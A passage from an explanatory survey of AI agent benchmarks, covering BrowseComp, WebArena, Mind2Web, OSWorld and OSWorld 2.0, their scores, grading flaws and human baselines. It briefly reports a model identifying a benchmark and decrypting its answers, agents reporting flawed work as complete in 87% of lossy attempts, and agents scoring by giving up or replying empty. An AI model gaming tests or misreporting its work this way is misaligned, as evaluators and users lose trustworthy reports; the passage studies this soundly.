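| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 36.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 7.8% | 83.3% |

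*With Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

The last column suggests that finding the evidence is harder than reading and combining it. When gpt-4.1 received all the relevant documents at once, it answered 93.5% of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the remaining questions. When it had to find the documents with BM25, it answered 14.6%.

Scores depend on both the search engine and the agent. Replacing BM25 with the better engine more than doubled Claude Opus 4's score. With the same engine, GPT-5 scored twice as high as gpt-4.1 and made more than twice as many searches. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of poor searching. It scored within about 10 points of gpt-4.1 when given the evidence, but fell 25 points behind when it had to search. It made less than one search per question, even though its instructions told it to use the search tool.

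These results may not hold for the whole web. The researchers enlarged the collection to almost 9.8 million documents and concluded that the ranking of search engines and agents stayed the same. But they ran that test on only two weak agents, and the better engine's advantage shrank, falling from about 7 points to less than 2 for Qwen3-32B. The 830 questions are also a selection, because each needed evidence that was still online and that o3 or the students could find. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus should therefore not be compared with scores on the full benchmark. Researchers were still using the collection in November 2026. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search methods, also tests agents on the questions using an independently built web collection of 400 billion tokens.

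### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

A fixed collection also lets researchers test agents with the evidence removed. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every relevant document from BrowseComp-Plus and left only the irrelevant and misleading ones. With no search tool, the six models tested had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions, given four attempts. With a search tool that could not find the evidence, they answered 6.2%. An agent that weighed its sources well would have noticed that the search was finding nothing useful and kept its original answer. These agents mostly abandoned theirs, though a collection with no relevant documents is a harsher test than the real web.

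Their search records help explain this. More than half of the queries were about something the model had thought of itself rather than found in a document. When a search returned relevant evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. So in many cases an agent recalls a plausible answer and uses the web to confirm it. This is a legitimate way to answer a question, and people do it too, but it only works for facts the model already knows.

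To test agents outside that range, the same researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Agents scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old. This is good evidence that a BrowseComp score overstates how well an agent can find things it knows nothing about.

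### Scores in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had reported scores of 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone and 86.6% for several copies working together. These scores exclude unintended solutions, such as those from runs in which the model identified the test and decrypted its answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, are very close together.

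| Model | BrowseComp score, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

OpenAI lists each model's best score at any effort setting. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 with tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code, on budgets of one to ten million tokens per question. Whenever the working text reached 200,000 tokens, the scaffold condensed it so the agent could continue.

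Such settings can change scores greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's official score is 83.4%, but *LiveBrowseComp* reports 61.4% in a scaffold that did not condense earlier text and stopped after 250 steps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are only 0.7 points apart, or about nine questions, and Chen and colleagues alone list eight questions where a correct reply might differ from the stored answer. BrowseComp is close to saturation and is no longer very useful for determining which of the leading models searches best. It still shows that these models find obscure facts far more reliably than people given two hours and a search engine.

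### What the scores leave out

OpenAI compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which it calls an "incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents". Contest problems have clear solutions, but much of the work that programmers and web researchers do does not.

BrowseComp is only a weak test of how well an agent judges sources. If an agent relies on a bad page, it can often notice the mistake because the other clues don't fit. Someone who asks whether a supplement is safe gets no such warning. Seal-0, a set of 111 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, comes closer to this situation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.3% on it, and the larger of Chen and colleagues' two agents scored 65.8%, compared with 80.5% on BrowseComp.

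BrowseComp also doesn't require an agent to show where its answer came from. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, researchers did ask for sources. With the better search engine, 92% of the documents o3 cited were relevant, compared with only 59% for gpt-4.1. A BrowseComp score would not reflect this difference. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their 2026 scores without a calibration error, so a user can't tell whether an agent that gets 9% of the questions wrong reports low confidence in those answers.

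Many real requests have no single short answer. DeepSearchQA, which Anthropic also ran on Claude Opus 5, has 900 tasks that ask for complete lists, so an agent loses marks for stopping too early. DRACO, from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on real users' questions, and the agent has to write a report. A judge model grades the report against experts' criteria for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. These tasks are much closer to what people use research agents for, but the grades are less dependable. According to Anthropic, changing the judge can move DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the order of the systems stays the same.

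## Carrying out tasks on websites

An agent can score well on GAIA and BrowseComp without changing anything on a website. But people also use the web to fill in forms, filter lists, place orders and change settings. An agent that searches well may do these tasks badly.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that asks for the weight of the economy-class baggage allowance on Qatar Airways. The airline publishes this, so an agent can find it with a search engine. Another task asks for United or American Airlines flights from London to New York that arrive between 8 and 11 p.m., using the flight-tracking site FlightAware. The agent has to enter the route and move a time slider to the right hours before the site shows the list. Operator, a browsing agent from OpenAI, failed to set the slider correctly, and better search skills would not have helped.

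*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for GPT-4 with its built-in tools. GPT-4 mostly read pages fetched through Bing and could not click or sort on many sites. It completed 60.5% of the Google Search tasks but only 2.4% of the Google Flights tasks. The paper's own agent, which used a version of the same model but could control a browser, completed 59.5% of the flight tasks.

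### Copies of websites: WebArena

Researchers can test how well an agent carries out tasks on websites by building copies of the sites and having a program check what the agent did. They can also send the agent to live websites and have people or models judge the result.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used open-source software to build copies of four types of website: a shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for software projects, and the management system of an online store. They chose these types after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, and filled the sites with data from real ones. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Because the sites are copies, an agent can place orders or delete reviews without affecting anyone, and an evaluator can reset the sites to the same starting state.

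The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many are variations on one another. In some, the agent must find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it must reach a certain page or change content or settings.

When a task has an answer in words, the grader compares it with a stored answer, either by requiring an exact match, looking for certain words, or asking GPT-4 whether the two mean the same, depending on the task. For other tasks, a program inspects the site. For example, if the user wants to ask the forum whether they need a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post is in the "nyc" section and contains the words "a car in NYC". A post that said "a car in New York City" instead would fail. Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent has to recognize this.

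For the human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures were fairly minor, such as giving a travel distance instead of a time or leaving out an email address. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks. When instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and its score fell to 11.70%.

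### The corrected version

WebArena's grading programs rejected many runs that people considered successful. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had people review agents' runs on several web benchmarks. According to their figures, which Xue and colleagues reprint, the reviewers judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 55.1% of its WebArena runs, while the official grader put its success rate at 30.8%. Across all the agents, the grader accepted only 53.8% of the runs that reviewers considered successful, and reviewers considered 21% of the runs it accepted to be failures.

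Developers also changed the grading, which made their scores harder to compare. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, describes a WebArena evaluation in which five copies of GPT-4.1 could vote on whether an answer was correct. The agent also received extra instructions for each category of task.

Amine El hattami and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow re-examined all 812 tasks and released a corrected version, *WebArena Verified* (2025). They clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and removed the model judge. One original task was to give the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* quotes an agent that replied with a street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The corrected task requires each airport's name, state and postcode. It also makes clear that two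 airports qualify. The agent named only one, so its answer was incomplete as well as hard to grade.

Agents must now also state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page, and whether they succeeded. This keeps the grader from passing some failed runs. In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent that should retrieve data only opens the page containing them. The original grader could pass this run, but the corrected one fails it. The new grader checks navigation and changes to a site by reading a log of the browser's requests, so evaluators can regrade an old run without restarting the websites.

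El hattami and colleagues tested one agent and found that the corrections reduced false rejections by about 11%. This seems modest given how many successful runs the old grader rejected in the study by Lù and colleagues, but the two studies used different agents and methods.

The corrected version's log check requires a particular browser request, so it can't fairly grade an agent that completes the same task through a site's programming interface. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which compares agents of both kinds, therefore keeps the corrected instructions but uses WebArena's older checks for many tasks. Tasks can also become unusable even when the sites are hosted locally. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a new way for agents to access the web, leaves out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded.

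### Live websites: Mind2Web and WebVoyager

WebArena covers only a handful of sites because copying a modern website is a lot of work. Live websites are much more varied, and they also have pop-ups, advertisements and redesigns. But evaluators can't reset them or inspect their databases, so they usually have to judge success from screenshots.

The original *Mind2Web* (2023) tests agents on saved pages from real websites. It has over 2,000 tasks from 137 websites in 31 subject areas, according to *Synapse* (2023), a paper on computer-control agents. The agent has to follow the path that a person recorded, so it gets no credit for finding another route. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the tasks in preparation for a live version, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated solution.

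WebVoyager tests agents on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. It has 643 tasks, most of which GPT-4 generated from examples and people then checked. Only 22.3% have a stable answer. The rest are open-ended or depend on things that change, such as ticket prices. In the original experiments, people looked at all the screenshots and actions from each run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. He et al. also tried GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, as a judge. It agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 runs when given every screenshot, but on 75.3% when given only the last one.

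The choice of judge affects the score. He and colleagues' agent scored 57.1% with GPT-4V as the judge and 63.0% when GPT-4o judged the same runs. An agent using Claude 3 Opus scored 52.8% with GPT-4V as the judge and 61.6% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager* and also found ambiguous tasks and differences in how evaluators ran it, which make published scores hard to compare.

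### Testing the high scorers again

By early 2025, developers had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager for two agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use. Xue and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was too easy, so they built a simple agent that could only search Google and open a result, and gave it 100 WebVoyager tasks. It completed 51% of them, so an agent can solve about half of the benchmark by searching, without operating a site.

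Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Of the tasks, 225 come from Mind2Web or a smaller live version of it, and 75 are new. They removed ambiguous tasks and sites that block bots, and promised to replace tasks that stop working. The search-only agent completed 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

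| Benchmark | Tasks | Websites | Grader | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | Copies of four main sites, plus a map and Wikipedia | Programs, with GPT-4 for some answers | 78.24% |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 live sites | People or GPT-4V | Not reported |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live sites | People or a model judge | Not reported |

Six agents attempted the new tasks. Each started on the relevant website and had instructions not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

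| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebJudge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Browser Use fell from about 90% on WebVoyager to 30%, slightly below SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The drop doesn't measure how much WebVoyager alone had inflated the score, because the tasks were also harder, the agent could not fall back on Google and had at most 25 steps, and people judged the results instead of the model used for its WebVoyager score. Still, the results are good evidence that 90% on WebVoyager did not mean an agent could operate most websites.

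Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. When asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, for example, it set the filter to 2001 to 2012. Navigation mistakes accounted for another 19.6%. Even on tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

### How well the automatic judge agreed with people

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, the automatic judge in the table, to make such tests cheaper. A model first lists the requirements stated in the task. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score at least 3. Finally, it uses these screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's closing message, which can be wrong. For example, when asked for Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and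 California as if they were nearby. WebVoyager's judge receives these messages, and Xue and colleagues found that false ones often led it to accept failed runs.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method. WebVoyager's method had reached 85.3% in He and colleagues' original experiments, which used a different model as judge, so a high agreement rate on one set of agents and tasks may not carry over to another.

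WebJudge agrees with people on 85.7% of runs, so it disagrees on about one in seven. Some of these errors cancel out, and its overall success rates differ from those based on human judgments by only 3.8 percentage points on average. But the gap for Claude Computer Use 3.7 was 9 points, which is too large for comparing agents with similar scores. WebJudge's instructions are also strict about filters. If a user asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the run fails because the filter hides items the user might want.

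In late 2025, the best of 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used GPT-5 and scored 42.3%. By September 2026, OpenAI was promoting its agent's speed on Mind2Web, saying that it finished tasks 1.9 times as fast with GPT-6 Astra and an updated scaffold as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Office work in a browser in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, reports in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task consists of a short brief and some files to edit. The agent sees only screenshots and works by clicking and typing, usually for up to 120 turns. A program then checks the saved files item by item. In a simplified example, the agent has to fill in a missing total, and the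 program checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

The program gives partial credit, so 98% is an average score, not the share of tasks completed in full. An agent that gets one item wrong in a long document loses only a little credit. WebArena would fail the whole task if one check failed.

Most of the points the leading agents lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair change that would separate the best models on browser use.

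Artificial Analysis audited the lost points of seven models. Five of them, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses. This is a big change from Operator's trouble with filters and sliders, although office programs are more uniform than 136 websites.

Agents rarely reported these losses. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. So a user can't rely on the agent's own report to find the few mistakes that remain. Running the task again doesn't always help either, because for the four models Artificial Analysis examined, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt.

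These 52 tasks can fairly be called solved, but that isn't true of tasks on every website. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some require the agent to understand audio or video. The best agent in its published results completed only 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. That agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, and newer models may do much better.

Artificial Analysis also ran the office tasks without a browser. The agents received the same briefs and files but edited the files by writing code. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way and cost much less to run. Each attempt cost $0.087 instead of $0.17 for Terra, and $0.94 instead of $2.90 for Opus 5.5. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, using code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%. An agent still needs the browser when a site offers no files to edit and no programming interface.

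## Reaching a required state on a desktop computer: OSWorld

Much office work happens outside the browser, in programs that each have their own menus, shortcuts and file formats. OSWorld tests whether an agent can do such work on a complete desktop. The agent uses a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with programs such as Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP.

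### How a task runs

One task is to update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. Before the agent starts, a setup program downloads the spreadsheet and pictures of receipts to the virtual machine, then opens the spreadsheet. The agent then receives the instruction and its first view of the screen.

Xie and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the screen to an agent. The simplest was a screenshot. The second was the accessibility tree, a text description of the windows, buttons and other elements, including their labels, positions and sizes. The third combined the two. The fourth, called Set-of-Mark, was a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn around the elements, so the agent could name a box instead of working out its coordinates. The accessibility tree gives exact positions, but it can be tens of thousands of tokens long, and some programs don't support it well.

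The agent responds with mouse and keyboard commands written in Python, such as `click(300, 540)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`. It can also drag, scroll and type. Earlier benchmarks for web agents often left out actions like right-clicking, or holding Ctrl to select several items. Besides DONE and FAIL, the agent can use a WAIT command to pause.

When the agent stops, the grading script brings the spreadsheet window to the front, fetches the file and compares certain cells with those in a correct copy. Scripts for other tasks check different evidence. In one task, the agent has to address an email reminder to everyone who hasn't paid tuition, and the script reads the accessibility tree to check which addresses are in the "To" field.

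### The formal definition, applied to two slides

Xie and colleagues formalize a task as a "goal-augmented" decision process, meaning that it includes the instruction as well as the states, observations and actions. In one simple OSWorld task, for example, the virtual machine starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

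| Term | Meaning | In this task |
|---|---|---|
| State sₜ ∈ S | Everything about the computer at step t, visible or not | The slides, the current selection, the clipboard, and all other files and settings |
| Observation oₜ ∈ O | What the agent receives; a function Ω produces it from the state | A screenshot of the Impress window |
| Action aₜ ∈ A | One command from the agent | Clicking on a slide, or pressing Ctrl+C |
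| Transition T: S × A → S | How the software responds to an action | After Ctrl+C, the clipboard contains the selected slides |
| Goal g ∈ G | The instruction | Duplicate the last two slides |
| Reward r: S × A × G → [0, 1] | The score at the end | 1 if the two copies are there, 0 if not |

Suppose the agent selects the two slides, presses Ctrl+C and then presses Ctrl+V. Ctrl+C changes the state, because the clipboard now contains the slides, but the screen looks the same. The agent can't tell from the next screenshot whether the copying worked, and finds out only after pasting. This is why the definition distinguishes the state from the observation.

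The reward depends on the action as well as the state because some tasks are impossible, and the agent earns the point on those by choosing FAIL. The definition also allows rewards between 0 and 1 for partial success, although *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, describes the original scoring as pass or fail. The remaining terms, which matter more for training an agent than for scoring one, are probability distributions over starting states and goals, a function that maps observations to goals, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

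### The 369 tasks

Nine computer science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months preparing the tasks. They searched forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, how-to websites, video tips and online courses for things people ask about. Of the 369 tasks, 268 require a single application and 101 require several. Examples of tasks that require several applications were scarce, so the students combined existing ones or designed their own. They adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks, including GAIA and Mind2Web. For each task, two authors who had not written it then tried to complete it, to find unclear instructions and faulty checks.

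Many published scores cover only 361 tasks, leaving out the eight that need Google Drive. A change of IP address or a network restriction can prevent those eight from starting properly, even if the evaluator has followed the setup guide. Xie and colleagues ask developers to state whether they included these tasks. Including them can change a score by at most about two percentage points.

Thirty of the 369 tasks, or 8.1%, are meant to be impossible. They require features that the software no longer has or that some user wrongly believed it had. These tasks test whether an agent recognizes that it can't do what the user wants, instead of doing something else and reporting success. The correct answer to them is FAIL, so an agent that never gives that answer can't score above about 92% on the benchmark.

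The infeasible tasks also let an agent earn points by giving up. An agent that immediately answered FAIL to every task would score 8.1%, more than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored in the original experiments. An agent that gave empty replies earned 38% on the airline part of τ-bench for the same reason. Points earned this way make the lowest early scores hard to interpret, but they don't explain scores of 80% or more.

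### People at 72%, the best agent at 12%

In the first experiments, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%. That agent was GPT-4 working only from the accessibility tree, without an image of the screen.

| Category | Share of tasks | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (LibreOffice Calc, Impress and Writer) | 31.7% | 3.6% | 71.8% |
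| Several applications | 27.4% | 3.0% | 73.3% |
| Daily use (Chrome, VLC media player, Thunderbird email) | 21.1% | 25.6% | 70.5% |
| Professional (VS Code for programming, GIMP) | 13.3% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| Operating system | 6.5% | 20.8% | 75.0% |
| All tasks | 100% | 12.2% | 72.4% |

The people who attempted the tasks were computer science students new to the programs. Half of the tasks took them less than 112 seconds each, though a significant number took 15 minutes or more. Their success rate was almost the same in every category, but GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the tasks in browsers, media players and code editors and almost none of those in spreadsheets, slides and documents or across several applications.

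Agents that received only screenshots did worse, with a best score of 5.8%. Such an agent has to turn an intended action, like pressing the Bold button, into exact screen coordinates, a step researchers call grounding. If the coordinates are slightly off, the agent presses a neighboring button instead. Xie and colleagues found that the models were bad at grounding. The models also tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, and they showed little knowledge of what the programs could do.

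Small changes to the screen also hurt the agents' performance. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent was doing fairly well and moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. The agent's success rate fell from 50.8% to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. It could sometimes switch back to the right window, but it failed to maximize a window that was too small.

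Locating elements on the screen has since become a much smaller problem. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find a described element in a screenshot, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on it without tools, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures on five web and desktop benchmarks. Among the runs that had actually failed, poor planning and failure to check the results were more common than mistakes in finding or operating elements.

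However, clicking mistakes are still among the ways current agents fail, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026). This benchmark divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses judge models to decide which ones the agent achieved. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent could reach the correct end state by a route that skips some of the subgoals, so the lower score may not mean that OSWorld is too generous.

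### Scripts instead of clicks

Because OSWorld checks only the end state, an agent can often complete a task without using the graphical user interface (GUI). The research group Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks to find out how often this is possible. One reviewer classified every task and another checked a random sample.

An analysis of OSWorld found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. One of these tasks is to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. Another is to install an extension in VS Code, which an agent can do through the editor's menus or with a single command. In a further 30% of tasks, the agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts.

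A spreadsheet task in this second group asks the agent to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. Someone using the mouse would probably go down each column, find the gaps and copy the values into them. An agent can look at the screen to find out which file is open and then edit that file with a few lines of Python:

```
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in "BCDE":
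        if sheet[f"{col}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{col}{row}"] = sheet[f"{col}{row-1}"].value
```

The script works from top to bottom, so it also handles several blanks in a row. The agent then saves the file. It may also have to reload the spreadsheet in Calc, because the grading procedure can save open files before fetching them, and saving the old version could overwrite the script's changes. If the cells have the right values at the end, the agent passes, even though it barely used Calc.

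Agents with a separate tool for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the GUI. An agent without the tool can still run scripts by opening a terminal with the keyboard and typing there. Epoch AI found a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 had no such tool and still installed two Python packages to build a table of contacts.

Most of the tasks are also short. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that counted the fewest actions (clicks, text entries and keyboard commands) each task requires. The median is six, the number needed to colour the background layer of an image green in GIMP. About 12% of tasks require more than 20 actions, and 5% require more than 50. One of the longest, which requires 104, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams and enter the detailed results in a spreadsheet.

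OSWorld lets agents complete some tasks with scripts, which seems reasonable for a test of computer use because using a terminal is also using a computer. Epoch AI considers the terminal tasks appropriate in a benchmark that is supposed to cover computer use broadly. A user who wants blank cells filled has no reason to care how the agent does it, and experienced Linux users often prefer the command line. If OSWorld banned scripts, it would test whether agents copy people's habits rather than whether they get the work done.

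This defence is less helpful to someone who needs an agent for a program without a scripting route, such as a government tax portal. That person needs to know how well agents do on the other 55% of tasks. No published breakdown shows this directly, but the total score sets a lower limit. If an agent scores 60% and has completed every task where a terminal helps, 45 of its points come from those tasks and 15 come from the remaining 55, a success rate of 27%. An agent that scores 86% must have completed tasks worth at least 41 of those 55 points, or about 75%, though some of these may be impossible tasks. Scripts could therefore explain most of a typical 2025 score, but not the best scores from 2026.

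Steelman Labs, a start-up, is more pessimistic. Its *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly work around the interface, and that their performance in tidy test environments doesn't carry over to real GUI work. It notes that the best agent at the time completed only 20.6% of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. But the paper on that benchmark attributes the failures to lost constraints, missed information and skipped checks, not to trouble with "basic GUI control or coding". The low score is therefore good evidence that agents were unreliable on long tasks, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't operate an interface.

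### Scores up to late 2026

The OSWorld team verifies results by running a developer's agent itself or, for institutions it trusts, by accepting records of the runs. It distinguishes three types of entry. A general model, such as Claude, can do many things besides use a computer. A specialized model is trained mainly for computer use. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a structured workflow, for instance one where one model plans and another finds the elements to click.

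Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the verified results up to August 7, 2026. All of them use the tasks as the team revised them in July 2025. The table gives the best result as of each date. The single models are general or specialized and use neither an accessibility tree nor a separate tool for code.

| Date | Best single model | Best multi-part system |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
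| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| End of December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% |
| End of April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
| August 7, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence Indeed, 90.2% |

Developers also publish scores that the OSWorld team has not verified. *OSWorld 2.0* gives 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026. Qwen3.8-Max's score is level with Claude Fable 5's, since one task out of 361 is worth almost 0.3 points. Even a two-point gap may be due to chance, because most verified entries come from a single run, and the two runs of Holo3, a specialized model from H Company, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

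Systems and single models need separate columns because a system can add a lot to the score of the model inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% as part of Pointer Agent, which can also run code. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% when it ran each task once and 69.9% when it ran each task ten times and selected one of the attempts. Repeating a task is easy on a virtual machine that resets, but on a real computer, repeating a task that sends an email could send the email ten times.

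The rise from 12% in 2024 partly reflects easier conditions. The first agents had at most 15 steps, whereas most of the leading entries now have 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But even its 15-step score is far above the 5.8% that the best screenshot-only agent achieved in 2024 with the same number of steps. Changes to the tasks may account for some of this difference, though surely not most of it.

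### What it means to exceed 72%

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, above the human score of 72.36%. The website Future Humanism (2026) called it the first general-purpose model to score above human level on desktop navigation. Among verified results, a multi-part system that selected among ten attempts had already passed the human score in December 2025, and single models passed it in April 2026.

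A margin of two or three points over that figure means little, because the students were beginners in these programs. Human baselines also vary a good deal between studies. When Xie and colleagues gave people 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions, the participants completed 88%. In WebArena's own study, other students completed 78% of a different sample. That 10-point gap is several times GPT-5.4's lead over the students on OSWorld.

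The students also attempted the tasks before the 2025 revision. Epoch AI assumes that their failures came from a mix of ambiguous instructions, lack of motivation and invalid tasks, some of which the team has since repaired. People might well score higher on the current version.

Scores in the mid-80s suggest that the best agents now complete short, self-contained jobs in a Linux program more dependably than a computer science student using it for the first time. Epoch AI doubts that the choice of Linux and free software matters much, because developers probably train their models on all the common operating systems. Leading agents scored 98% in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which supports this view.

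These scores don't show that an agent can do an office worker's job. *OSWorld 2.0* describes the original tasks as "short and narrow" and notes that they rarely involve more than one or two applications. Epoch AI gives adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as typical examples. Both are usually small parts of a larger task, and an agent that can do each part may still lose track of the larger task. Developers have begun to report scores on the longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 instead. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a score for OSWorld 2.0 but not for the original.

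## Long workflows and partial credit: OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has only 108 tasks, but each is a whole piece of work, such as submitting an expense claim or preparing a month's purchase orders. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. These times are estimates. Two annotators gave a range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. The paper gives no human success rate to compare agents with.

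### Binary and partial scores

Pass-or-fail scoring works for short tasks, but on a long task it gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that left out a single attachment. Each task in OSWorld 2.0 therefore has a list of weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average. When the agent stops, the grader checks the end state against all of them, in no fixed order, so the agent can take any route.

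Suppose task i has checkpoints with weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the agent met checkpoint j and 0 if it didn't. Then:

- credit for task i: pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcᵢⱼ
- partial score: the average of pᵢ over all tasks
- binary score: the share of tasks with pᵢ = 1

An agent that earns 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 on four tasks has a partial score of 60% and a binary score of 25%.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

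In one task, the agent has to claim back the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The user tells the agent that the receipts are in the inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the employer's guidelines are already open, but gives none of the numbers that the form requires.

The paper follows one agent through this task. The agent first read the guidelines, which assign an account code to each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, for example). It then went through the receipts. One from Airbnb lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99, which is the amount to claim. The agent found the user's employee number and cost center in an old expense report, the only place they appear. It matched the flights and accommodation to the bank charges, and wrote a Python script that put screenshots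 of the evidence into three Word documents. Finally, it filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and submitted the claim.

While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim, so the agent has to recheck what it has already done. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask them before it submits.

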